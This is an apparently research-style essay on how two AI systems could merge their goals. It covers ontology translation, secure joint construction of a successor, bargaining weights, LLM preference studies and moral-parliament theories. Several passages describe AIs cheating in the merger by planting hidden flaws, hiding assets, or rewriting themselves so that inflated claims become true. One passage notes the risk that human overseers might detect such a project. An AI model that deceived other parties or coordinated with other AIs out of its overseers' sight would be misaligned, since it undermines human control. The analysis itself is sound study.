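The corridor is among the easiest of such problems, but the map still loses information. When a state is translated from one model to the other and back, the middle of the five locations comes back as itself only 28% of the time. De Blanc's observation that this round trip nearly recovers the original state is true at the ends. The search also found several maps that no small change would improve, and de Blanc reported the best of ten runs. P and S might prefer different maps.

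De Blanc presented the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions, which two AIs with different bodies would not share. Because the map depends only on how states behave and what the agent observes, it can't preserve a distinction that affects neither. If P wants real paperclips and not perfect imitations, but no action it can take would tell them apart, then a map that swaps the two is as good as one that doesn't.

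The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes the usual examples for having fairly obvious answers, unlike some cases that people might really face. A commenter on Dai's post about humans makes the related point that many translations would have the robot go on collecting change in its old surroundings and would differ only in unfamiliar situations. P and S would therefore also have to bargain over which translation to use, and their dispute would be about situations that neither has met.

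People don't seem to have solved the problem either. Dai thinks we mostly keep our everyday picture of people and objects and consult physics only in limited circumstances. Dai doubts this will still work in a future where people have countless copies or have merged into group minds.

### Letting each AI use its own model

P and S could avoid translating their goals into a common model of the world by each scoring the successor's plans in its own model. Critch and Russell's rule works this way, and the two models need to share only actions, observations and the number of steps. Scoring plans separately also settles what "I" means in P's goals, because P's model can represent P and the successor as different things.

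The drawback is that P's mistakes about what exists become part of the successor's goal. Suppose P wants to lock up phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that early chemists thought burning materials released. P's utility is the square root of the share of the resource that the successor uses for phlogiston containers, and S still wants staples. If P's model predicts every observation as well as S's does, the weights never change, and the successor permanently uses half of the resource on containers for a substance that doesn't exist. P considers this a success, and nothing in P's model gives the successor a reason to stop.

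If P's model predicts badly, P loses its influence instead. Suppose S's model gives each observation twice the probability that P's does. After ten observations, P's weight relative to S's has fallen to 1/1,024, and P's share of the resource to about one part in a million. Unlike separate scoring, De Blanc's method might have saved something for P by matching phlogiston with whatever in modern chemistry behaves most like it, such as a material's capacity to burn.

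Some ideas have no close match in a new model of the world. One commenter on Dai's post argues that discovering that something doesn't exist causes far more trouble than discovering that it consists of smaller parts. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* page gives the loss of faith in God as a clear example. Dai disagrees, because a world of people and matter without gods is fairly similar to one with gods, at least compared with a world of particles.

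But the loss can still change what an agent does. Another commenter considers someone who cares about avoiding a god's displeasure above everything else. Almost any choice has some small chance of affecting that, so this person hardly ever acts on their other preferences. Once they stop believing in the god, those preferences determine all their choices. If P were such an agent, S would have bargained over the goal of avoiding the god's displeasure without learning much about P's other preferences.

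De Blanc suggests giving an agent many possible models in advance, with its utility function already translated into each. P could do this before merging and still score plans separately. If P gave S's chemistry a substantial chance of being right, it would lose less weight, and it would know what it wanted in a world without phlogiston. It could also choose the translation without S's agreement. But P can prepare only for models it has thought of, and the successor may later discover one that neither parent had considered.

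## Building a successor that both sides can trust

All the deals so far assume that P and S can build a successor that does what they agreed, and that neither can cheat along the way. Dai's account of how they might do this starts from Tim Freeman's proposal for how one AI could prove to another which code it runs. The AI agrees to be replaced by a new machine, and both AIs watch the machine's construction so that both know what code it contains. The old AI then hands over its resources and shuts down. Showing the other AI its code wouldn't be enough, because it might be running something else.

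Dai pointed out that if the second AI also hands over its resources and shuts down, the result is a merger. Dai called this technique secure joint construction. It is meant to replace courts as a way to enforce deals, but P and S still have to bargain over the weights.

### The four steps

P and S first exchange proposals until they agree on a design. S could cheat by including a flaw, such as a routine that switches the successor to staples after ten years. P can't count on finding it, because Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a given thing. But P can reject any design it doesn't understand and insist on one simple enough to check, which it can't do when it must verify an AI that already exists.

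Next, they build the successor while both sides watch. S might try to swap a component or change the code after P has inspected it, so each side needs its own sensors at the site and the right to stop the work. Dai acknowledged taking the necessary technology for granted.

Transferring resources is more dangerous. Suppose that P hands over its half of the resource and S keeps its own. If the successor already pursues the merged goal with equal weights, S can threaten war and demand everything. P would have fought, but the successor would surrender. Surrendering scores 0.5 for the successor, since staples get their full utility of 1 and paperclips get nothing. Fighting at even odds scores only about 0.48, even though the successor would divide whatever it won between the two goals.

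Under Dai's remedy, if only one of S and P transfers, the successor acts exactly as that agent would have acted. It pursues the merged goal only after both have transferred, so neither side can lose by transferring.

The fallback works only if the successor can tell whether S has handed over everything, and S may have a hidden factory. P and S could add a clause that cuts a party's weight if the successor ever finds that it hid assets. They could also transfer their assets in small, visible steps, so that a party has given up little by the time it sees the other stalling. Some assets can't be transferred in steps, such as a privilege that a third party has granted to P or S.

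Finally, the original agents shut down. If they are supposed to shut down simultaneously, each could gain by waiting for the other to go first. But the successor already holds their resources, so it can supervise both shutdowns. A secret copy of S would have few resources to fight with unless S had also hidden some.

Dai conjectured that secure joint construction allows the same cooperation as is possible between programs that read each other's code. Two readers examined this in a simple game, where each player names a joint plan and a fallback to use if the other names a different plan. They concluded that Dai was right, as long as the joint plans can include shared random choices.

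### When one side can't check the work

In the scenario *AI 2027*, an American AI and a weaker Chinese one create a successor with a mixture of their goals. Gatlen doubts that two unequal AIs could build a successor together. If the American AI is much more capable, the Chinese one can't tell whether the American one is building the successor honestly. Gatlen compares this to the lemons problem in economics, in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones offer less for all of them.

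Suppose S thinks there is an even chance that P will rig the successor to ignore staples. An honest merger must then give S at least 64% of the resource, for a utility of 0.8, because half of that matches the 0.4 that S expects from war. If S puts the chance of cheating at 60%, it would need the whole resource. This suspicion leaves less of the resource for an honest P, so P also has a reason to make its work easy to check. But a much weaker S would expect less from war and might accept a riskier merger.

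The stronger AI may not trust its own work either. Gatlen guesses, from intuition, that the scenario's leading AI would have about a 7% chance of learning within a month how to give a successor the right goals. If it takes longer, human overseers might notice the project, or another developer might produce a more capable AI.

### Lies that become true

By watching the construction, P can see what code the successor will run, but not whether S told the truth about its goals when they set the weights. Ngo pointed out that an AI could overstate how much it wants something, then rewrite itself to make the claim true. In Ngo's example, an AI demands more cake, claiming that it gets very angry without it. Even if the AI is bluffing at first, it may gain by modifying itself to really get angry, and Freeman's method would then confirm that the anger is real.

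P could gain this way without giving up its interest in paperclips. Suppose the odds of war are even, and P rewrites itself to value the resource in proportion to its amount. It is now less averse to gambles, so it can hold out for more, and its share under the Nash solution rises from 50% to about 61%. If S does the same, the two are equal again, but their frontier is now a straight line and they need a lottery again. The table shows the results measured by the agents' original goals.

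| Who rewrites itself | P's share | P's original utility | S's original utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| P only | about 61% | 0.778 | 0.628 |
| Both | all or nothing, at even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Dai replied that the merger can't rest on the goals each side reports, or even on the goals it now has. The parties would need a way to find out each other's real goals, perhaps from records of how each AI was trained. Dai also thought that a superintelligent AI could probably guess another AI's goals well from its own knowledge and simulations.

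Ngo was not convinced, because as equally intelligent agents become smarter, they have more intelligence for deceiving each other as well as for detecting deception. The AI's behavior when it was less capable doesn't show whether it is being honest now, because a sincere change of goals can look the same as better concealment. Ngo added that if the parties could reliably discover each other's real goals, they wouldn't need Freeman's method to prove them.

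Another suggestion was that AIs might learn to reveal their internals in a way the other side can verify, if the other side does the same. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly knowingly left some of each other's spies in place. If a flock of geese set off the warning radars, the spies could report that no attack was coming.

Such openness would expose a lie that P is telling now, but not a change that P made to itself last year, when it first foresaw the merger. To detect that, S needs records that predate the change and that P could not alter. Even perfect records might not be enough if P's developer trained it from the start to drive a hard bargain, because S would have no earlier, more modest goal to find. The exchange between Dai and Ngo doesn't settle whether a goal like that should count in full.

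### Finding the goal inside a neural network

A neural network's behavior comes from its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and nobody wrote a utility function into it for P and S to copy. Marcellino questions whether AIs could feasibly prove anything about each other if their "source code" is a neural network. One reply was that superintelligent AIs may no longer be built as neural networks. If P and S do train their successor as one, they might still not know what goal it has acquired, even if they both see every example it learns from.

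Dai suggested that an AI could isolate the part of its network that evaluates outcomes instead of writing its goal down. The successor could then run both P's and S's evaluators and maximize a weighted average of their outputs. Dai conceded that the parties would probably still need to look inside the evaluators to set the weights. Gatlen believes that a model's values are fused with the rest of its network, and gives a 90% chance that the scenario's strongest AI would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with 99% accuracy.

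Dai answers such objections by appealing to competition. If some AIs are almost as intelligent as the rest and have goals that are easy to separate, they can merge and outcompete AIs that can't. Ngo agrees that mergers depend more on whether agents' goals are legible to others than on whether the agents maximize expected utility. Companies can merge partly because they have the fairly clear aim of making money for their shareholders. Royal marriages could unite Spain because the interests of a few royals stood in for the messier interests of whole countries. The advantage of merging gives AIs a reason to simplify their goals. But Ngo notes that few agents want simpler goals for their own sake, so they also have a reason to agree not to compete in this way.

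### How consistent language models' preferences are

A language model without a written utility function may still choose as if it had one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders because undecided models often pick the same letter, "A" or "B", every time. They fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some random variation.

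In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Random answers would produce cycles 25% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

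Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the model's choices. This gives Dai's proposal some support, because information about the model's preferences can be read from its internal activity. But a probe can do this without finding a separate part of the network that P could remove and hand over.

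Another of their experiments comes closer to installing a merged goal. It trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose each outcome about as often as the members of a simulated citizens' assembly did. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority choices rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended questions, however, it named its own highest-utility option 30% of the time, down from 36.6% before training. P and S would need much better results before giving up everything they own.

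Later studies have reproduced the basic finding. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found fewer preference cycles in more capable models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

But Zhou and Ackerman found that these preferences did not motivate the models to work harder. They told each model that if its essay, translation or other text won a competition, the sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the model's favored outcome only 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time. A utility function fitted to P's answers might therefore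 predict P's stated preferences but not how P would use its resources.

The wording of the questions matters too. In Mazeika and colleagues' results, GPT-4o treated one Japanese life as worth about ten American ones. When a critic reworded the questions, the model's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. Mazeika agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one for one. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a similar criticism of surveys of models' cultural values, which often don't check whether the results come from the design of the test. The successor in a merger has to copy exchange rates like these, so S would want the wording that makes P easiest to satisfy.

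In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that a model may contain several consistent rankings and use a different one each time it answers. They asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues showed that, in nearly all their tests, random errors around a single ranking could not explain the inconsistencies. For the runaway-car dilemmas, their best-fitting account used the equivalent of almost five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B, but only one for Gemma 4 31B.

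This conflicts less with the low rate of cycles than it seems to. Chawla and colleagues used a stricter test that also depends on how often a model makes each choice, and their models had at most about 35 billion parameters, while Mazeika and colleagues' largest open model had 405 billion. Still, if P is a mixture of this kind, it would have to settle its own goal before it could bargain with S over a joint one.

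### Holding the loser to a lottery

When goals can't be shared, as in the cake case, the parties may need a lottery, and the loser will want to back out. Gatlen describes a lottery that involves no successor. Suppose a fight would give the stronger AI a 40% chance of ending up in control and the weaker one a 10% chance, and would otherwise destroy both. Both would do better with a lottery that has an 80% chance of deleting the weaker AI and a 20% chance of deleting the stronger one. But no third party is powerful enough to ensure that the losing AI is deleted.

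A successor could enforce the result of a draw between the two AIs' goals, if the steps come in the right order. In Dai's example, two AIs each need 60% of the accessible universe. If they hold the draw before building the successor, the loser still has its resources and would have a 40% chance of success by going to war, compared with none if it honored the draw. The AIs should instead transfer all their resources to the successor first and have it make the draw before it adopts either goal. The successor then becomes an ordinary maximizer, as in Slepnev's recipe, and the loser no longer has the resources to fight it.

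The draw also has to be safe from tampering. P and S can each pick a number from 0 to 9. The successor adds the two numbers and chooses paperclips if the last digit of the sum is 0 to 4, and staples if it is 5 to 9. If P picks at random, every last digit is equally likely whatever S picks. But if S sees P's number first, it can choose the result, so both must submit their numbers in encrypted form before either reveals its own.

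### Coalitional agency

Parties that can't build a successor they trust may prefer a partial merger, in which each keeps some power. Ngo compares this to a marriage. If each spouse decides some matters alone, their decisions will sometimes clash, and the outcome won't be Pareto-optimal. Letting one spouse decide everything on behalf of both would prevent these clashes, but once in charge, that spouse would have little reason to keep considering the other's wishes. Countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

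Ngo's proposal, coalitional agency, treats a group like this as a single agent whose parts keep their own goals. The parts act through an incentive-compatible decision procedure, meaning that each does best by following it honestly. A weighted sum isn't incentive-compatible, because each party can gain by misreporting its utilities. The parties would bargain over the procedure instead of over outcomes, so they wouldn't have to foresee every choice.

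Ngo sketches how the parts could make decisions together. They would form beliefs through a prediction market, where a part makes money only if it turns out to be right. They would choose a plan by bidding for the right to carry it out and collect its reward, so a part that exaggerates the value of its plan pays too much. One reader objected that a part might still overbid to mislead the others and profit later. The parts would vote on values, because no later event can show that a value was correct. They could use a random ballot, in which the group draws one vote at random and follows it. A vote matters only if it is drawn, so a part has no reason to vote for anything but its favorite.

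For P and S, one random ballot over the whole resource is a coin toss worth 0.5 to each. If they instead hold a separate ballot for each of 100 equal parcels, each party gets close to half of the resource and an expected utility of about 0.706, which is almost as good as a full merger. But separate ballots work badly for the finely mixed grains, because a party that wins a grain it can't use has no reason to make the other's product from it. Each party's utility then falls back to 0.5, unless they trade grains and bear the transaction costs.

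Ngo hypothesizes that ideal bargainers would often settle on a procedure like this, but presents the idea as a rough sketch and offers no proof. One critic argued that the parts might pick a leader at random, which would turn the coalition back into an ordinary maximizer. Ngo replied that countries that become dictatorships tend to lose out to those that don't.

An incentive-compatible procedure gives P a reason to bid and vote honestly while it belongs to the coalition, but not a reason to stay. Once P's data center raises P's chance of winning a war to 90%, P expects 0.72 from war, which is more than the 0.706 it expects from the ballots, and it still has the means to fight.

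## Bargaining among moral theories inside one agent

Members of Ngo's coalition can leave when their prospects outside it improve. Philosophers have studied a coalition whose members can't leave, made up of the moral theories that one person thinks might be true. They ask what that person should do when the theories conflict. For example, someone might have a credence (degree of confidence) of 90% in egoism, the theory that we should look after ourselves, and 10% in total utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize everyone's total happiness.

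The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested that such a person should imagine a parliament. In Bostrom's (2009) *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, the delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. In the example, the egoist delegates would win on most issues, but the utilitarian delegates could give way on those in return for support on the issue they care about most. The person might then live selfishly, except for donating part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival. Bostrom offered the parliament as a metaphor that gets things roughly right rather than a finished theory.

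### Credence instead of power

The moral parliament resembles a merger in that parties with different goals have to share one agent, but the parties get their influence differently. P's influence over a successor depends on what P could get by fighting, while a theory's influence depends only on how likely the person thinks it is to be true. Delegates can't gain influence by planting explosives or building a data center. They also can't leave, so nobody has to enforce their deals.

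Since the delegates are imaginary, we can also choose how they behave. Bostrom wanted to stipulate that they don't blackmail each other, according to a comment quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion aimed at making the model precise. The drawback is that imaginary bargaining lacks some of the facts that real bargaining has. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that there is no real outcome if the theories fail to agree, so we have to choose a disagreement point.

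The aims also differ, because P and S each want to achieve their own goal, while a morally uncertain person wants to do what is right. We could therefore treat the person's problem as a gamble on which theory is true instead of as a negotiation.

### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The most popular proposal treats moral uncertainty as a gamble. Each theory gives every option a choiceworthiness, a number that measures how strong the moral reasons for that option are. For each option, the person multiplies each theory's number by their credence in that theory and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. The total is a weighted sum, like the successor's goal, with credences in place of bargaining weights.

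Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give an example for comparing the proposals. A mine is flooding, with 10 giraffes in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. Blocking one shaft will save all the animals in it, but those in the other will die. If you block neither, some of each will survive. If you partly block both, all will die. On the philosopher Peter Singer's view, a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's. On Shelly Kagan's view, it counts a quarter as much.

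| Option | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

If you give each view a credence of 50%, blocking B has an expected choiceworthiness of 12.5 and blocking neither has 12, so you should block B. But in the original story, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive if you block neither, which should be worth 18 on one view and 9 on the other, instead of the 16 and 8 that Kaczmarek and colleagues list. With those values, blocking neither has an expected choiceworthiness of 13.5, so you should block neither.

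The answer also depends on counting a giraffe as 1 on both views. If we instead scale each view from 0 to 1, blocking neither scores 0.8 and blocking B scores 0.75, so range normalization reverses the choice, as it can for P and S. A common unit is harder to find for theories that differ more. For example, it isn't clear how to compare a small loss of happiness with the wrongness of breaking an absolute rule against eating pork.

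### Voting under the prospect of a lottery

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) recommends proportional-chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This prevents a majority from ignoring everyone else. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes on different issues or propose a compromise.

With equal credences, Singer and Kagan get 50 delegates each. If they make no deal, each side votes for its favorite, and B and A are equally likely to win. Singer's delegates value this lottery at 15 and Kagan's value it at 7.5. Blocking neither is worth 16 to Singer's delegates and 8 to Kagan's, so both sides should vote for that.

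If your credences are 70% and 30%, the lottery is worth 17 to Singer's delegates and 6.5 to Kagan's. Singer's delegates will now reject a deal in which every delegate votes to block neither. But both sides gain if, for example, 60 delegates vote to block neither and 40 vote to block B, which is worth 17.6 to Singer's delegates and 6.8 to Kagan's. Newberry and Ord don't specify a formula for choosing among such deals.

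They add a trick that Bostrom had already described. The delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but the person then takes the option with the most votes. This keeps the incentive to compromise without leaving the decision to chance. In the example, the person blocks neither shaft, although Singer's 70 delegates could have made the person choose B if they had known the real rule.

The trick can also backfire if 30 delegates want something the other 70 consider terrible, while those 70 split their votes almost evenly among four options they like about equally. Under a lottery, the 70 have no reason to unite, since they have a 70% chance of an acceptable result either way. But the terrible option has the most votes, so the person chooses it.

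Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliament with Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, which favors pork pie, and 30% to the view that only vertebrates matter, which favors linguine with clams. She gives another 10% to a view that counts all animals, which favors lentil curry, and 20% to a rule against pork that allows the other two dishes. She would eat the pie if she followed her most likely theory, and the clams if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible (50%). Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. They think maximizing expected choiceworthiness would probably give the same answer.

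### Credences as exponents

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the voting with the Nash bargaining solution, using each theory's credence as the exponent on its gain. An AI might gain bargaining weight by copying itself, but copying a theory wouldn't add weight, because the theory's credence would have to be divided among the copies.

One candidate for the disagreement point is the random dictator, a lottery in which the agent acts on one theory, chosen with probability equal to its credence in that theory. With equal credences in the mine example, the solution is to block neither shaft. With credences of 70% and 30%, the solution is a lottery with a 57.5% chance of blocking neither and a 42.5% chance of blocking shaft B.

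Credence counts twice here, once in the dictator lottery and again in the exponents. A participant in the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* discussion argued that two theories should have equal bargaining power if they start from a lottery that already reflects their credences. Unequal power would make more sense from a neutral starting point, such as the way a typical person lives.

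Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also worry about why the product favors compromise. Someone unsure whether to fund poverty relief or animal welfare may want to split the money. If each theory values donations in proportion to their size, the product can favor a 70-30 split. But it gives the same score to a lottery with a 70% chance of giving everything to poverty relief and a 30% chance of giving everything to animal welfare. Most people who want to split their donations would probably be less happy with the lottery. The product protects each theory's expected value, but doesn't ensure that each gets something in the end.

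### Dividing the resources

Kaczmarek and colleagues begin with the idea that a person should spend a share of their resources on each theory equal to their credence in it. Some large donors divide their giving this way. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming children is worth five times as much as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. Under a proportional split, she gives 60% of her money to deworming. If the two theories share a scale, she maximizes expected choiceworthiness by giving all of it to deworming, because a dollar for deworming scores 3.4 (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1) and a dollar for soup kitchens scores 2.6.

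But a strict proportional rule can waste resources. If Jane is torn between creating more happy people and preventing births, she might fund fertility and contraception equally, and the effects would cancel out. Malaria nets would be better under both theories. In the mine example, dividing the bricks between the shafts would kill every animal.

Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore treat the proportional split as the disagreement point and let the theories' representatives trade. Suppose one side assigns a value of 10 to giving all of Jane's money to fertility, −10 to giving it all to contraception and 3 to giving it all to nets, while the other side reverses the first two values. With equal credences, the Nash solution gives everything to nets. With credences of 70% and 30% in favor of fertility, it gives about 66% to nets and 34% to fertility. At those credences, maximizing expected choiceworthiness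 would give everything to fertility, which scores 4 against 3 for nets.

When the options can't be divided, as in the mine case, each representative gets a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the agent's credence in its theory. The representatives can agree beforehand on what the winner will do. This is the random-dictator point again, but Kaczmarek and colleagues use equal exponents, so credence enters only through the lottery.

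If the representatives can't agree on a single option, the person could either carry out the lottery or take the option most likely to win it. If someone has 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% credence that they must not, carrying out the lottery means a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds that plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

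The table compares the methods on the mine example, using the listed values.

| Method | Credences 50-50 | Credences 70-30 for Singer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, giraffe = 1 on both views | Block B | Block B |
| Newberry and Ord, with a compromise like the one above | Block neither | Block neither |
| Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, random dictator | Block neither | 42.5% chance of B, otherwise neither |
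| Kaczmarek and colleagues, with the lottery | Block neither | 37.5% chance of B, otherwise neither |
| Kaczmarek and colleagues, without the lottery | Block neither | Block neither |

The weighted sum can also choose the compromise, but only if the credence in Singer's view is between 25% and about 43%. Newberry and Ord add that no weights would make the sum choose a compromise that is worse according to both theories than some lottery between their top-ranked options.

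### Choosing what happens without a deal

Moral theories have no actual conflict to fall back on if bargaining fails, so the choice of disagreement point is partly a matter of taste, and it greatly affects the result. With credences of 70% and 30% again, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's exponents, the chance of blocking B is 67% if the disagreement point is the value of each view's worst available option, which is 0 for both. If we count only Pareto-optimal options, the worst values are 10 for Singer and 5 for Kagan, and the chance falls to 25%. Using the random dictator as the disagreement point gives 42.5%.

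The first disagreement point has an obvious fault, because it depends on the option of partly blocking both shafts, which nobody wants. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that ignoring such options would solve this. Apart from that, they would choose whichever disagreement point gives the most satisfactory results overall.

Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a more principled answer. In a market, people who fail to reach a deal keep what they own, so each theory should keep its share of the person's resources. This works well for money but is less convincing for the mine, where a theory owns only a chance to decide and the person may not intend to carry out the lottery.

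### Decisions taken together or apart

The bargaining methods can give different answers depending on whether a person considers two decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund homeless support or efforts to prevent human extinction. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarian delegates slightly prefer killing one person and strongly prefer funding the extinction work. Common-sense delegates slightly prefer funding homeless support and strongly prefer not to kill.

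| Plan | Utilitarian value | Common-sense value |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

Under the Nash approach, Jenny should toss a coin for each choice if she considers them separately. All four plans are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 on both theories. If she considers the choices together, the Nash approach selects the plan that follows each theory on the choice where that theory has more at stake, which has a value of 9 on both theories. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness selects this plan whether she considers the choices separately or together, as long as the values of separate decisions add up.

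Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny should compare all the plans she can decide on now. She can easily settle both issues at once, but she can't plan the rest of her life in detail. Newberry and Ord similarly recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament. These replies handle Jenny's case, but they don't help when two decisions arise years apart and the first is over before anyone can trade it for the second.

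Some people also face only one important decision. Participants in the Polymath discussion considered a choice in which one theory says that A is vastly worse than B, while a slightly more probable theory says that A is a tiny bit better. With only one decision, the delegates have nothing to trade, so A may win. One suggestion was to have them bargain before they know which decisions will arise. A delegate could then give up influence over minor choices for more influence over any with very high stakes.

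Separate votes can also produce cycles. If three equally likely theories rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord consider this a serious defect. A single vote on everything would prevent cycles, but it would be too complicated to carry out.

### Theories with enormous stakes

The main attraction of bargaining is that a theory can't gain influence merely by assigning larger numbers, as it can under expected choiceworthiness. Those numbers can let a very unlikely theory determine what someone should do, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. For example, about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, according to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, so someone who is almost certain that insects feel nothing might still have to devote their life to reducing insect suffering.

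Bargaining also demands less of someone with a little credence in a strict theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who could buy his dream car or give the money to a charity that saves children's lives. He mostly accepts common-sense morality, which permits either, but has some credence in Singer's view that he must donate. Since donating is acceptable on both views, expected choiceworthiness seems to require him to donate everything. In the market model, he must donate only the share allotted to Singer's view.

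The protection isn't complete. Suppose a person has two options and gives only 1% credence to the theory that favors the second. That theory's delegates can still get their way in full if they would lose nothing from a breakdown in bargaining compared with accepting the first option, and the likelier theory's delegates would lose more than 99 times as much from a breakdown as from giving in. If the disagreement point is the random dictator, the unlikely theory instead gets exactly a 1% chance of deciding.

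Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also question whether fanaticism is a mistake, since a small chance that an act is terribly wrong can be a good reason not to do it. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead that suggests no method will be fully satisfactory, because any approach to uncertainty either lets tiny chances of huge stakes dominate, is too cautious about pursuing large gains, or makes inconsistent choices across situations.

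### Which compromises people prefer

These arguments rely heavily on philosophers' intuitions about particular cases. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether other people prefer the sum or the product. Participants imagined advising a health department and had to pick the "best compromise" among three proposals affecting three equally large groups. The proposals would lower the cost of a medical visit, shorten waiting or travel times, or lengthen lives.

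In one example, one proposal saves the three groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, and another saves each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

The main test used 18 scenarios in which the sum and the product favored different proposals. Three people answered each scenario in each of four contexts, giving 216 answers. Moore and colleagues repeated this with different visual aids. With no chart, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum, compared with 33% each for random choice among three proposals. With charts, 67% to 76% matched the product. Even people who saw only a chart showing each proposal's sum as an area favored the product.

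The charts may have helped people understand the task. When the sum and the product favored the same proposal, only 42% of participants without charts chose it, compared with 64% to 76% of those with charts. People also preferred the product to a rule that helps the worst-off group most, and to versions of the sum that subtract a penalty for inequality, except at settings where the two rules never disagreed.

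The result supports the Nash solution less than it seems to, because the product depends on where we put zero. If every group had already saved $50 and we counted those savings, the first proposal would have the larger product, 1,162,851 against 1,030,301. Participants may simply have disliked proposals that gave one group almost nothing. They also all lived in the United States and judged compromises between groups of people. Someone who wants to treat patients fairly may not think moral theories deserve fair treatment.

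### When credences depend on the option

Expected choiceworthiness, like any sum with fixed positive weights, ranks one option above another whenever every moral theory does. Szabo and Modgil (2025) show in *Accounting for Context* that this can fail if an agent adjusts its credences separately for each option.

In one example, a small robot in a burning hospital has time to save only one of two rooms. The left room holds scarce insulin that could save many patients later, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. The robot has 60% credence in a theory that calculates the consequences of each act, which gives the left room a value of 1 and the right room 0. It has 40% credence in a theory that applies rules where it has them and calculates consequences otherwise, which gives the left room 4 and the right room 3. The left room therefore ranks higher under both theories.

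The robot has little computing power, so it trusts its calculations less. It multiplies its credence in a theory by 0.1 wherever that theory relies on calculation, then rescales the credences to add up to 1. Both theories rely on calculation for the left room, so the credences stay at 60% and 40%. For the right room, the second theory uses a simple rule about saving lives instead of calculation, so its credence rises to about 87%. The left room scores 2.2 and the right room 2.61, so the robot chooses the right room even though neither theory recommends it.

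Szabo and Modgil don't consider this a defect and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every group reverses when we combine the groups. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had higher admission rates than men within departments but a lower rate overall, because a larger share of them applied to departments that were hard to get into.

The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't justify going to the right room. The robot has used different weights for the two options, as in the example of Alice, Bob and the two cancer cures. If it applied either set of credences to both rooms, the left room would score higher, by 2.2 to 1.2 or by about 3.6 to 2.6. If the robot doubts its calculations, it could instead revise its estimate of how many people the insulin would save. Either theory might then rank the right room higher, which would give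 the robot a reason to go there.

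## Averaging the parameters of neural networks trained on different goals

The moral parliament is a thought experiment, but developers already merge neural networks trained on different goals by averaging their parameters. They do this without writing down a utility function or bargaining over how much weight each goal gets. The important question for P and S is whether the averaged network acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the original goals.

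### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, wanted one model to suit people with different preferences. The usual approach is to train a model on a weighted sum of rewards, which are scores that training tries to increase. This is close to building Dai's successor from scratch, but every new set of weights requires a new training run. Rewarded soups need only one run per reward:

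1. Take one pre-trained model and make a copy for each reward.
2. Train each copy to maximize its own reward.
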